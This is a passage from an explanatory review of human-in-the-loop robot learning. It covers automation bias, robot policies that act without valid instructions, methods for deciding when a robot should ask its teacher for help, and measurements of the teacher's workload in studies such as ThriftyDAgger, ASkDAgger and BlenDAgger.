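This bias depends on when people see the machine's answer. Dzindolet and colleagues tested a device that identifies targets. People who saw its answer together with the scene relied on it too much, while people who had to decide first tended to keep their own answer, even when the device was more accurate. This gives some support to the advice in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a person should decide before seeing the machine's recommendation, but deciding first could also make a teacher reject good plans.

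Attention is a separate problem. People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them as time goes on, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. They can also stop checking because the machine has been right so far. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which pilots noticed only about 30 per cent of the changes that should have made them revise a flight plan. In another, pilots noticed one of 32 unexpected changes in what an automated system was doing.

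If the teacher relaxes as the robot improves, this can cancel the benefit of the improvement. Suppose a robot gets one movement in ten wrong and its teacher stops 90 per cent of the errors, so one movement in 100 does harm. After more training, the robot gets only one in 50 wrong, but the teacher has relaxed and stops only half of the errors. One movement in 100 still does harm, even though the robot makes a fifth as many mistakes. In other experiments in the review, people relied too much on automation when they had several tasks but not when they had only one. A teacher who uses the robot's independence to get other work done is therefore particularly likely to miss an error.

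In the MIT experiment, most of the waiting happened because people hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed attention. Averaged over all the designs, aircraft waited 264 seconds per session for this reason, compared with 82 seconds while the person was dealing with them and 35 seconds while the person was busy with another aircraft. The simulation ran about four times faster than real operations, so the absolute times don't carry over. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) estimates that, even with a veto design, delays in noticing reduce the number of aircraft one person can handle by 36 per cent.

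Someone who notices a possible problem still has to choose when to step in. Intervening early may stop a plan that would have worked, while intervening late may leave too little time to fix the problem. Dekker and Woods call this a dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, writing about air traffic control, where some proposals would have controllers step in only for exceptions. Some of the people supervising the block-placing arm probably faced it too, since they often let the arm complete most of a faulty approach before touching it.

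### Robots that start when they should not

When a robot relies on asking questions, nobody is watching when it makes a mistake it is confident about. A more basic fault is that many current vision-language-action models can't refrain from acting.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six trained vision-language-action (VLA) models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. They gave each model an empty instruction from 200 starting positions. The arm moved in all 1,200 attempts. Five of the models completed an unrequested task in 30.5 to 94 per cent of their attempts, depending on the model. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but it touched the stove in 198 of its 200 attempts.

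Impossible instructions didn't stop the robots either. The researchers gave two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model instructions such as "paint the cabinet red". Both moved every time, and one completed some other task in 61 per cent of attempts, the other in 73 per cent. The same models followed possible instructions more than 90 per cent of the time, so the instruction affected which task the robot did but not whether it started.

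Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Every example pairs an instruction with a demonstrated movement, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still, so a model never sees an example where the right action is to wait. The experiment shows that designers can't assume a robot with nothing to do will stay still. It measured whether the arm moved but not how confident the model was, so it doesn't show how many of these errors an uncertainty score would catch.

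The researchers tried three remedies. The simplest, putting the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, stopped none of the six models. Three completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success rate on its real tasks fell from 75.5 to 1 per cent.

Another remedy was to check whether the instruction had any effect before the arm first moved. The software compares the model's planned action for the given instruction with its planned action for an empty one. If the two are nearly the same, the instruction has had no effect, so the arm stays still. For five models, this check held the arm still in at least 96 per cent of attempts with empty or meaningless instructions and blocked no more than 5 per cent of real instructions. With the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22 per cent of real instructions and let through 34 per cent of attempts with the instruction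 "xxx", even though the researchers had set the similarity threshold separately for each model.

The last remedy was further training in which 15 per cent of the instructions were blank or meaningless and the right response was to hold still. Three copies of one model were trained this way. None completed a task after a meaningless instruction, although two often let the arm drift by more than 5 centimetres. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, all three still moved every time and completed some other task in 66 to 70 per cent of attempts. The models had learned to recognise blank or meaningless instructions, but not to recognise when a task was impossible.

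Failure detectors can be unreliable on new runs too. The SAFE-style detector in the RESCUE tests raised false alarms about five times as often as its setting was meant to allow. Chen and colleagues report that people respond less to alarms that are often wrong, and that an aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time tends to be worse than having no aid.

### Asking where a mistake would matter most

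Robots judge their own uncertainty imperfectly, so some researchers have them decide when to ask based on how serious a mistake would be. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) considers a robot that practises by reinforcement learning and can get into states it can't leave by itself, for example by pushing an object off the table. Normally somebody has to watch for this and put the object back.

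Their robot learns to predict which states are irreversible in this sense from a person's yes-or-no labels. An object that falls on the floor stays there, so the person can find the moment it fell by repeated halving, which takes about ten labels for a run of 1,000 states. The robot avoids states that it predicts to be irreversible and calls for help if it enters one anyway. In simulated tasks, it needed fewer interventions than earlier methods to learn equally well.

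This reduces the number of irreversible mistakes, but the robot has to make some of them to learn what they are. It also calls for help only after the object has fallen, which is acceptable for a wooden block but not for a glass of water.

ThriftyDAgger's risk score has the same drawback, because it learns from attempts that failed. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, found a way to estimate the danger without any failures. People slow down when they have to be precise, so the speed of a demonstration shows where the tight spots are. The method trains a network to predict the teacher's speed in each state, and then calculates

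risk = disagreement within the policy ensemble / (average speed + its standard deviation).

Suppose the teacher moves at 10 centimetres a second in open air, with a standard deviation of 2, and at 2 centimetres a second near the peg, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ensemble's disagreement is 3 in open air and 1 near the peg. The risk is 3/(10 + 2) = 0.25 in open air and 1/(2 + 0.5) = 0.4 near the peg. With a limit of 0.3, the robot asks for help near the peg, even though the ensemble disagrees less there. A robot that used disagreement alone would ask for help in open air and attempt the peg by itself.

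Four people with robotics experience used the method to train a real arm to reach a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance. Every training attempt succeeded, compared with about 40 per cent under EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help based on disagreement alone. The safer method also needed fewer interventions, averaging 10.5 against 16.5 for the shaft and 16 against 20.3 for the ring.

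The arm also learned more. In tests after training, it succeeded every time on its own, while an arm trained with EnsembleDAgger succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time with the shaft and 55 per cent with the ring. Oh and Matsubara explain that a robot that keeps failing early in a task gets little practice at the later parts.

Avoiding mistakes doesn't always help a robot learn. In a simulated task with narrow gaps, the researchers tested a human-gated method in which a program acted as the human teacher and stepped in early to prevent mistakes. It had the fewest failures during training, but the resulting policy succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the speed-based method. The cautious teacher kept stepping in at the same places, so the robot saw too little of the rest of the task.

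The researchers set the threshold so that about half the training states counted as risky, so the person was seldom free for long. The method also relies on a teacher who slows down where precision matters, and someone in a hurry may not. The arm copied the person's hand movements directly, whereas with a joystick, speed might reflect the controls more than the task.

More recent methods use other signs that a step is delicate, such as past takeovers in AIM and imminent contact in *Assistron*. A fixed rule like *Assistron*'s is more predictable, but it treats picking up a sponge and picking up a wine glass as equally risky.

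### Choosing a safeguard

Asking protects best against errors from missing information when the robot can detect what is missing, such as which of two bowls the person means. Nobody has to watch the robot, and it stands still until it gets an answer.

A robot that asks only when it is unsure can still make a confident misreading, such as going for the bowl in the middle of the picture instead of the middle one in the row. The teacher can catch that error by reading the plan carefully before approving it, or by vetoing the action if they happen to be looking. The robot should therefore wait for approval before any action that can't be undone, however confident it is. Such actions need to be fairly rare, or the teacher will get used to agreeing.

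Approving the plan beforehand doesn't help when the plan is right but the ring slips out of the gripper. If the arm is moving slowly, the teacher or a sensor has more time to stop it.

A robot that starts without an instruction needs a safeguard outside the learned model, because the teacher has no reason to be watching at that moment. The simplest safeguard is a lock that blocks all movement until a person types or confirms a command. Jang and colleagues point out that this lock handles empty instructions but not impossible ones, so the robot would still need a separate check that the task can be done.

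### When stopping is unsafe

All these safeguards depend on the robot being safe when it stands still. A self-driving car can't always stop in its lane to wait for the teacher's answer, because the car behind may hit it. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 40 metres in 1.5 seconds, and almost 270 metres if the teacher needs ten seconds to turn to the screen and understand the road.

A vehicle that asks for help in traffic has to ask early and do something safe until the answer comes, such as slowing down, keeping its distance or pulling over. It can ask early about roadworks that it sees from far away, but if a child runs into the road, it has to brake without asking. Driverless vehicles already in service have to handle both situations.

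The same applies to some robots that don't operate on roads. A robot arm that freezes while pouring from a kettle keeps pouring, and a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step may fall over. Their designers have to decide in advance how the robot can pause safely at each stage of the task, for instance by tipping the kettle upright before asking. The simulated aircraft at MIT paused by circling the target until someone gave an order. This kept them in the air, but each target could be hit only during a 20-second period, and an aircraft still waiting at the end of it missed its chance.

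## The burden on the teacher

A robot that can pause safely still needs someone to come and help it, and one that never pauses needs someone to watch it. Researchers measure this burden by counting what teachers do or by asking them how hard the work was. Counts can miss work that isn't recorded, such as watching, while questionnaires depend on what teachers noticed and how they felt about it.

### Counting takeovers and actions

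In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues write the burden formula from *LazyDAgger* slightly differently:

burden = C × (L + I),

where C is now the number of takeovers, L is the delay in switching to the robot and back, and I is the average number of actions in each takeover.

A long delay makes even approving plans a heavy burden. If L is 20 actions, a teacher who leaves other work 20 times to approve a plan with one click has a burden of 20 × (20 + 1) = 420. Approving plans is quick only for someone already at the screen, and the formula doesn't count the time that person spends sitting there.

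### Three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues tested four methods on ten people, who each supervised three simulated robot arms threading rings onto pegs. Between calls for help, the participants played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs. When a chime sounded, they had to leave the game at once to help a robot, while any others that needed help waited. With HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to step in, participants played no game and watched all three robots throughout.

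Each method ran for 350 steps. The table gives averages per participant. The burden column uses an assumed value of 20 for L, because the paper doesn't give one.

| Method | Takeovers | Teacher's actions | Burden if L = 20 | Rings threaded | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 410 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 676 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 420 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
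| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 337 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger's burden, for example, is 7.9 × 20 + 179.4, or about 337. ThriftyDAgger had the fewest takeovers and actions and SafeDAgger had the most, so ThriftyDAgger's burden is the lowest and SafeDAgger's the highest whatever the value of L.

A robot that asks badly can be more work for the teacher than one that never asks. With SafeDAgger, robots asked for help more than twice as often as people chose to step in with HG-DAgger, and the robots threaded fewer rings. Participants complained that SafeDAgger's robots kept asking in very similar situations and left them able to make very little progress in the card game.

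HG-DAgger's burden of 410 is misleading because it leaves out the time participants spent watching the robots. They paid attention for all 350 steps but were in control for only 198. Because they were already watching, though, they probably needed far fewer than 20 steps to take over. If every step of attention counts as work and switching takes these participants no time, HG-DAgger's burden is 350. ThriftyDAgger's burden is then lower only if L is below about 22, since (350 − 179.4)/7.9 = 21.6, and SafeDAgger's is lower only if L is below about 5.

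Participants took roughly two seconds per action at the controls, so 20 steps correspond to about 40 seconds. That seems long for changing screens but could be about right for someone walking over from another room. If a switch takes five seconds, or 2.5 steps, the burden is about 199 for ThriftyDAgger and 289 for SafeDAgger, both well below 350. But SafeDAgger still does badly relative to the work done. Even with no switching delay, its teachers performed 78 actions per ring threaded, while HG-DAgger took 69 steps of attention per ring.

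The card game gives a more direct idea of how interruptions affect people. In sessions of a little over ten minutes, people spent 365 seconds controlling robots with ThriftyDAgger and 448 with SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger left them about 58 per cent more time for the game, but they found 86 per cent more pairs. Fewer interruptions seem to have helped them play better as well as longer. With only ten people, though, the difference in pace could have other causes.

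After trying all four methods, participants rated mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5. Both ratings were lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for the other two. Hoque and colleagues suspect people found HG-DAgger hard because they had to follow three robots at once, which is close to the worst case for a human-gated method. A person watching a single arm might have found it much easier. The runs were too short to show whether less demanding supervision leads to better learning.

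### Alerts that people can ignore

In their paper on learning when to call for help, Jiang and colleagues used a physical experiment to test how alerts affect workload. Twenty people each supervised Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, on three ten-minute missions to explore an outdoor area. The robot usually found its own way but sometimes got stuck or went back and forth over the same ground. Participants could help by marking a point on a map for it to walk to. Throughout each mission, they also had to check the robot's camera images and confirm or reject the objects it had identified.

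On one mission the robot gave no alerts. On another it followed fixed rules, alerting the person if it moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new ground in 10 seconds. On the third it used alerts learned from 134 simulated missions. The order was random. Workload is the NASA-TLX questionnaire score, which normally ranges from 0 to 100.

| | No alerts | Fixed-rule alerts | Learned alerts |
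|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | none | 47% | 63% |

The learned alerts led to significantly lower workload and more exploration than either of the other conditions. But almost two thirds of the drop in workload (7.8 of 12.1 points, using unrounded scores) came with the fixed rules, even though fewer than half of those alerts led to useful help. People said they had trouble dividing their attention between the robot and the images, and that alerts meant they didn't have to keep checking. One wrote that it was "Great to have assistance while I was verifying objects".

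This looks like the opposite of the SafeDAgger result, in which frequent calls were worse than none, but the two studies interrupted people in different ways. SafeDAgger's participants had to stop their game and steer an arm every time, while Spot's supervisors could ignore an alert, and helping usually meant placing a point on a map. The comparison conditions also differed. HG-DAgger's participants only had to watch, whereas Spot's supervisors had to check images even when they got no alerts. A crude alert is probably worth having if people can dismiss it quickly and would otherwise have to keep looking up from something else.

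The learned alerts were not explicitly trained to reduce workload. The training reward gave 1 point for ordinary progress and between 6 and 11 points for an alert that led to useful help. It subtracted 1 point if the robot raised an alert, got no help and made progress anyway. It did not penalize useful alerts for taking up the teacher's time. The lower workload seems to have been a side effect of avoiding alerts that achieved nothing.

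People did not trust the robot significantly more with learned alerts than with fixed-rule ones, or find the learned alerts significantly more useful. Their trust was slightly higher with the fixed rules. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a robot that calls when it stops moving matches what people expect. The robot used the points people marked to get moving again but did not learn from them, so the study doesn't show whether fewer alerts would leave a learning robot short of data.

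Most of Spot's supervisors were novices, who may find this kind of work harder. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes a benchmark in which people follow a robot's instructions to help it recover from failures. Novices gave higher average ratings than the other group on all four workload scales the paper compares. The paper also notes that a short trial with few actions may be one that failed early. A low burden is therefore a good result only if the robot also completed its task.

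### Simon's questions and the teacher's control

Workload isn't the only thing that matters to teachers. Cakmak and colleagues also asked the 24 people who taught Simon the names of paper shapes how much control they felt they had and which way of teaching they preferred. Everyone taught four concepts, one in each of four ways:

- Simon asked no questions.
- Simon asked a question after every example.
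- Simon asked only after an example that had taught it nothing, or once more than 80 per cent of the possible examples would teach it nothing.
- Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

Accuracy was higher in the three sessions with questions than in the one without, where only six people taught the exact rule. It did not differ significantly among the three sessions with questions. Questions didn't save time, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the rule.

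People had trouble telling when to stop teaching. When Simon asked no questions, they overestimated how much it knew and stopped too early. When it did ask, they underestimated how much it knew, but their estimates were more accurate. Cakmak and colleagues think that questions would have saved time if everyone had taught until Simon knew the rule. A robot could help by showing what it has learned, as the dish-stacking arm did when its questions revealed which preferences it was still unsure about.

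After each session, teachers rated who had been in control, from 1 (the teacher completely) to 7 (Simon completely). When Simon asked after every example, the average was 4.46, close to equal control. Even so, teachers felt significantly less in charge than in any other session. Some liked this. One said that constant questions made teaching "really easy because I didn't have to think". Others felt bombarded with questions or felt they had little part to play. A teacher who stops thinking about what the robot knows will also find it harder to choose a useful example or notice a bad question.

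When they had to choose between the last two methods, two thirds of the teachers preferred inviting questions to letting Simon decide when to ask. They liked having help available without giving up control. The other third found it less effort to let Simon decide. One drawback of inviting questions is that the teacher has to remember to do it, and some forgot.

These preferences come from a single session with a simple task, and each method was always paired with its own concept. Some people judged a method's ease by how natural its concept seemed, so a preference for inviting questions may partly reflect which arrangement of paper shapes they found more natural.

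### Questions that people don't answer

Simon's teachers were free to ignore its questions. They answered a larger share of them when Simon asked after every example than when it waited for a reason or an invitation. Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to answer more readily if Simon asked less often.

The quality of the questions probably explains part of this. Simon sometimes asked about an uninformative pair as a step towards a useful one, and these intermediate questions made up a larger share of its questions when it asked less often. Teachers noticed, and instead of answering, some tested Simon on the pair it had asked about and found that it already knew the answer. When Simon chose when to ask, most of the questions teachers declined were these intermediate ones.

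The teacher's own plan may also have mattered. When Simon asked few questions early on, people worked out their own order of examples, and a later question could seem out of place even if its answer would have been useful. Cakmak and colleagues recommend that a robot avoid uninformative questions and establish early who is leading the session. They also suggest that it could try to infer the teacher's strategy and ask questions that fit it.

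A pointless question takes a few seconds to answer, but it can also make the teacher less willing to answer the next one. The burden formula leaves out this effect, and the calculations that choose the most informative question usually assume that the teacher will reply.

### Keeping to one subject

The order of questions can also add to the teacher's work. A robot learning to tidy a kitchen might ask where a cup goes, then whether a pan can go in the dishwasher, and then come back to the cup. Each question may be the most informative one available, but the teacher has to keep changing subject. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that choosing questions only for what the robot will learn can make training worse by slowing teachers down or leading them to make more mistakes.

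Suppose an answer takes three seconds and every change of subject adds four. Twelve questions that change subject each time take 12 × (3 + 4) = 84 seconds. If the robot groups its questions into three subjects, it might have to skip some of the most informative ones and ask 16 instead, but the teacher would still finish sooner, in 16 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 60 seconds. The robot would also learn more if the teacher made fewer mistakes. In the earlier calculation, wrong answers one time in ten removed nearly half of the information Simon could get from its best question.

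Racca and colleagues compared three strategies on NAO, a small humanoid robot, with 26 people as teachers. In the first, the robot always asked about whatever it was most uncertain of. The second aimed to reduce the teacher's workload by making the questions flow from one to the next, and the third combined the two. They found the combination a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing. Combining the strategies may mean getting less information from each question, which is reasonable if the alternative is a confused teacher.

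### Including workload in the decision to ask

A robot can also predict how much work a question will be before asking it. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *To Ask or Not To Ask* for a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. Picking up food with a fork is difficult to automate because a slice of banana needs a different movement from a carrot. The robot can choose one of six movements itself or ask the person which one to use. But people may not want the robot if they have to answer a question before every mouthful.

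The researchers ran an online study to predict workload. The participants were 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with them, and three occupational therapists who simulated having them. They answered questions from a pretend robot every one or two minutes, sometimes while adding numbers or transcribing a video. Depending on the question, they had to pick a food from a list, draw a box around it, or explain why the robot had failed to pick it up. After each question, they rated how demanding it had been.

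A simple linear model then learned to predict workload from the starting level and the recent history of questions, including their type and difficulty and what else the person was doing. The robot asks if

gap > w × predicted workload,

where w sets how much weight workload gets. The gap is an optimistic estimate for the second-best movement minus a pessimistic estimate for the best one. It is large when the robot could easily be wrong about which movement is better.

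Suppose the robot expects its best movement to work 70 per cent of the time and the next best 50 per cent, with a margin of 20 points either way. The optimistic estimate for the second is 0.7 and the pessimistic estimate for the first is 0.5, so the gap is 0.2. If w is 0.4 and the predicted workload is 0.4, the limit is 0.16, which is below the gap, so the robot asks. If the predicted workload rises to 0.6, the limit becomes 0.24, which is above the gap, so the robot tries its best movement instead.

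Nineteen people, including one with multiple sclerosis, then tried a real robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The robot mostly asked about the banana and handled the other two by itself. Its task success was 26 per cent higher than with a robot that never asked, and the change in workload was 47 per cent lower than with one that always asked. The robot that always asked was slightly more successful at picking up the food.

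A robot that asks fewer questions to spare people effort may drop more of their food. In the online study, people with mobility limitations and the therapists reported a slightly higher average workload than people without limitations, 0.40 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations using a workload model trained on their data, the robot asked about only 33 per cent of foods, compared with 87 per cent using the model for people without limitations. Its average success per attempt fell from 0.67 to 0.34, hardly better than the 0.29 for a robot that never asked. Banerjee and colleagues tuned the method separately for each model, so the difference in workload may not fully explain these results.

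Group averages can also be wrong about a particular person. The participant with multiple sclerosis gave low workload ratings to every method, including the one that always asked. This may be because the participant often asks for help in daily life and found the robot's questions easy by comparison. It would make sense to let users set the weight on workload themselves, and the researchers treat the balance between success and workload as a personal preference.

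The predictions also depend on the questionnaire. Banerjee and colleagues list several known weaknesses of the NASA-TLX: it is subjective, it can put too much emphasis on task difficulty, and researchers dispute how to combine its parts into a score. The team used a shortened version and looked mainly at changes in workload, which should reduce these problems but won't remove them.

### Reading cues instead of asking

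A robot does not need to ask a question if it can learn the answer by observing the person. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) describes a feeding robot called WAFFLE that works out when someone is ready for the next bite. The user wears glasses with sensors that detect head movements and the vibrations of chewing and speech. The robot waits while the person chews or talks, and then brings the fork closer.

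Seventeen people compared WAFFLE, a robot feeding system that reads cues such as chewing sounds, with a robot that fed them at fixed intervals and one that waited for them to open their mouths. In all seven comments about workload, people said that reading cues reduced it, and in 11 of 15 comments about responsiveness, they described feeling in control, even though they gave no commands. But one person said that the robot sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing, so they had to watch it. Errors in reading cues can therefore bring back the monitoring that the system was meant to remove. WAFFLE also only has to detect whether someone is ready to eat, and a robot couldn't learn from chewing sounds whether to keep a cup away from a laptop.

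### Making corrections easier to give

Better questions do nothing for a teacher who has to steer a robot arm through an awkward correction. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, make this easier by combining the teacher's movements with the robot's. In most human-gated systems, the teacher has full control during a takeover and has to guide every part of the movement, including parts that the policy was already doing well. With BlenDAgger, the arm carries out

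α × robot's action + (1 − α) × teacher's action,

where α is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. The software calculates it separately for horizontal movement, height and rotation, so a teacher can lower the gripper while the policy continues to turn it.

The robot's share of control is high when its action points in a similar direction to the teacher's, when the situation resembles its training data, and when the teacher pushes the controller gently. Suppose similarity is 0.9 and confidence is 0.8. The robot's share is about 0.64 if the teacher pushes at a fifth of the controller's full strength, but less than 0.01 at three fifths. The software averages each new value with the previous one so that control doesn't change too suddenly.

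This goes against the original argument for HG-DAgger, which gave the driver full control because sharing it could feel like a delay and lead to oversteering. The delay does appear when the teacher and the policy each have a fixed half share of control. In a simulated coffee-making task, a robot arm controlled this way took 1.15 seconds to move roughly as the teacher wanted. BlenDAgger took 0.20 seconds, close to HG-DAgger's 0.15. Most of this speed seems to come from giving the teacher more control when the policy is uncertain. A version that set the shares by uncertainty alone took 0.33 seconds, while one that used only the strength of the teacher's push took 1.02 seconds.

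Two of the researchers trained real robots to put a can in a cupboard and to scoop almonds into a bag. After five rounds of corrections, robots trained with BlenDAgger succeeded in 70 per cent of tests with the can and 50 per cent with the almonds, compared with 40 and 15 per cent for HG-DAgger. Across all the experiments, collecting data with BlenDAgger took 5.9 per cent less time. The number of steps the researchers spent correcting the robots did not differ reliably between the two methods, so the improvement in learning seems to come from the blended movements, which began and ended more smoothly and stayed closer to what the policy had already learned.

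Fourteen novices then used both methods on one of the two tasks. They finished successful attempts faster with BlenDAgger and spent fewer steps correcting the robot. In the burden formula, C × I went down. Their workload ratings gave a Bayes factor of 0.54, which means the data were a little under twice as likely if the methods didn't differ in workload as if they did. Smith and colleagues treat anything between a third and 3 as inconclusive. The factor for how smooth the corrections felt was 0.26, which is evidence that people noticed no difference, even though the measured movements were smoother.

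Perhaps steering was only part of what made the task tiring. With BlenDAgger, as with the other method, participants had to watch every attempt and decide when to step in. Fourteen people may also be too few to detect a modest difference in workload.

The novices' corrections were less useful for training than the researchers' own, though blending helped with them too. On the almond task, one or two rounds of novice corrections with HG-DAgger reduced the robot's success rate to zero, while corrections made with BlenDAgger improved it. On the cupboard task, BlenDAgger did better with the first policy that the novices corrected but not with the second. Letting the policy do some of the steering may protect the robot from novices' clumsy corrections, even if it doesn't make the job feel easier for them.

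## Systems that combine questions with corrections

Combining questions with corrections can catch more errors because the errors a robot doesn't suspect are often different from the ones its teacher doesn't notice. Suppose a robot plans 100 wrong actions and its software flags 70 of them. A teacher who catches 80 per cent of errors by watching would stop 80 alone. If the robot asks about the 70 it flagged and the teacher still catches 80 per cent of the other 30, together they stop 94.

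Combining questions with corrections is difficult because the teacher has to spend time watching the robot. A teacher who leaves the room and only answers questions misses the 24 errors that watching would have caught. The teacher of Chernova and Veloso's 2009 car, which both asked questions and accepted corrections, avoided this by watching throughout. Later designs try to catch some such errors with less of the teacher's attention.

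### Showing the plan when unsure

Most robot-gated systems discard the robot's planned action when it calls for help. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows its plan instead. In one test, a robot arm assembled a model engine by following commands that named a coloured bolt and a numbered hole. When the arm was unsure, a screen showed which bolt it planned to pick up and where it would put it.

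If the teacher approves the plan, the arm carries it out and the software stores it as a demonstration. If the plan is wrong, the teacher clicks on the right bolt and hole, and the arm uses those instead. The teacher can also relabel the wrong plan with the command it matches. For example, if the command was to put the red bolt in hole 3 and the arm planned to put the yellow bolt in hole 5, the software stores that plan under the command "put the yellow bolt in hole 5", so one question can produce two demonstrations.

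ThriftyDAgger's user sets how often the robot may call for help. ASkDAgger's user sets a target for the results: the share of bad plans that lead to a question (sensitivity), the share of good plans that the robot carries out without asking (specificity), or a minimum success rate for robot and teacher together. To reach a sensitivity target, the software works as follows:

1. It takes a window of recent plans that includes enough rejected ones, at least 15 in the robot experiments.
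2. It adjusts the older uncertainty scores, because uncertainty generally falls as the policy improves.
3. It fits a curve that gives the chance of a bad plan at each level of uncertainty.
4. Nobody has judged the plans that the robot carried out without asking, so the software marks each of these as good or bad at random, with the chance given by the curve.
5. It finds the threshold that would have caught the target share of bad plans. It repeats the last two steps several times and uses the median threshold.

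The fourth step matters because the teacher mostly judges plans that the robot was unsure about. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, with a target of 90 per cent, the software caught 89.9 per cent of errors with this step and 62.8 per cent without it.

The robot also asks at random, whatever its uncertainty. If the threshold alone catches a share s of bad plans and the robot asks about any plan with probability p, then

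sensitivity = s + p(1 − s).

In the robot experiments, the target was to catch 0.9 of the bad plans, and p, the probability of asking a random question about a plan the threshold did not flag, was 0.2. The threshold itself therefore had to catch only 87.5 per cent of the bad plans. Luijkx and colleagues use random questions mainly to get answers across the full range of uncertainty, but the teacher also gets to review one in five of the robot's confident mistakes.

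The software then gives those mistakes extra weight in training. With the settings in the paper, it is more than 20 times as likely to replay a recent plan that the teacher rejected at an uncertainty of 0.2 as one the teacher approved at the same uncertainty. This weighting helped when a simulated robot moved from packing simple shapes to packing household objects, but made little difference before that.

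High sensitivity requires many unnecessary questions. The published figures for the digit test imply that, to catch 90 per cent of its errors, the software also asked about 44 to 50 per cent of the images it would have got right, depending on how often it asked at random. These figures cover all of training, including the early stages when the model was poor. A robot with a better measure of uncertainty would ask less, but a user who sets a target of 90 per cent should still expect to be interrupted.

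### What the extra replies are worth

Luijkx and colleagues compared ASkDAgger with SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and a simpler method on four simulated pick-and-place tasks. They trained ten policies per method, each with 300 demonstrations. ASkDAgger did at least as well as the other methods on every task and needed the teacher to supply the action in far fewer demonstrations.

The system did better mainly on objects that the training commands had never named. The researchers had put some of these objects in the training scenes as distractions. When the robot picked one up by mistake, relabelling turned the mistake into an example of how to handle that object. This is an advantage in a cluttered kitchen, but it doesn't show that the robot could handle an object it had never encountered.

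ASkDAgger's advantage depends on how much work each kind of reply takes. If only demonstrations take effort, ASkDAgger is clearly ahead. If approvals take as much effort as demonstrations, it is about level with the other methods on familiar objects. If relabelling does too, ASkDAgger requires the most total work, though it still does better on unfamiliar objects.

In the engine test, approving a plan took an average of 3.7 seconds, relabelling 7.5 and demonstrating 7.0. Resetting the scene, processing the image and moving the arm added about 33 seconds to each action, so a complete cycle took about 37 seconds with an approval and 40 with a demonstration. Approving instead of demonstrating nearly halves the teacher's reply time but hardly shortens the cycle. These times come from one 45-minute recording, and the researchers have not measured mental load in a study with participants.

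ASkDAgger combines questions with approval but doesn't include live correction. The teacher judges the planned pick and place locations, but nobody has to watch the arm move, so the bolt could slip on the way without anyone noticing. Luijkx and colleagues suggest that future work could let the teacher take over during the movement.

### Choosing what kind of help to request

In ASkDAgger, the teacher chooses which reply to give, but a robot can also decide for itself whether it needs an example, a label or some other input. In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova studied this with a robot that had to learn what counts as a main dish, snack, fruit or drink. It could ask to see an example of fruit, ask what a particular object was, or ask once which of its 90 measurements, such as colour, size and weight, were relevant.

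Some versions followed a fixed order, starting with the question about measurements. Another chose each question by calculating

usefulness = w₁ × separation + w₂ × balance.

Separation is how clearly the robot distinguishes the most likely examples of each category from the least likely. Balance is the number of examples in the smallest category divided by the number in the largest. If the robot has two examples of snacks and four of every other category, its balance is 0.5, and one more snack would raise it to 0.75. The robot simulates the possible answers to each question and asks the best question only if it expects the total to improve.

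When packing a lunchbox, robots that used any of these strategies reached their best accuracy after about 20 questions. Robots that asked only for examples or only for labels needed about 40, and their best accuracy was lower. Much of the advantage came from the question about measurements. A robot that chose its questions at random improved sharply whenever it asked that one.

The ability to wait helped when the scene changed slowly. In a second task, the food changed state as someone prepared lunch, with pasta going from box to pot to bowl. Each robot had 60 questions, and the scene changed every 20 steps. The robots that asked at every step used up their questions after seeing only three scenes. The robot that could wait spread its questions over 374 steps, or about 19 scenes, and was significantly more accurate than all the others after 50 questions.

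But its teacher had to be available for more than six times as long. About half of its questions asked for examples, compared with 13 per cent under the fixed order of measurements, examples, then labels. Bullard and colleagues acknowledge that examples take the teacher more effort and that their calculation ignores this. One of the researchers acted as the teacher, so the study provides little evidence of how an ordinary user would cope. Bullard (2019), in *Managing learning interactions for collaborative robot learning*, argues that people should not have to keep track of what a robot knows over long periods, which is a good reason to let the robot choose when to ask.

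*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a method that chooses among demonstrations, corrections, preference queries and critiques. In a critique, the teacher calls a movement good or bad. INQUIRE treats every reply as a choice between movements, so it can compare all four types of interaction by how much information each is expected to provide about the teacher's reward function.

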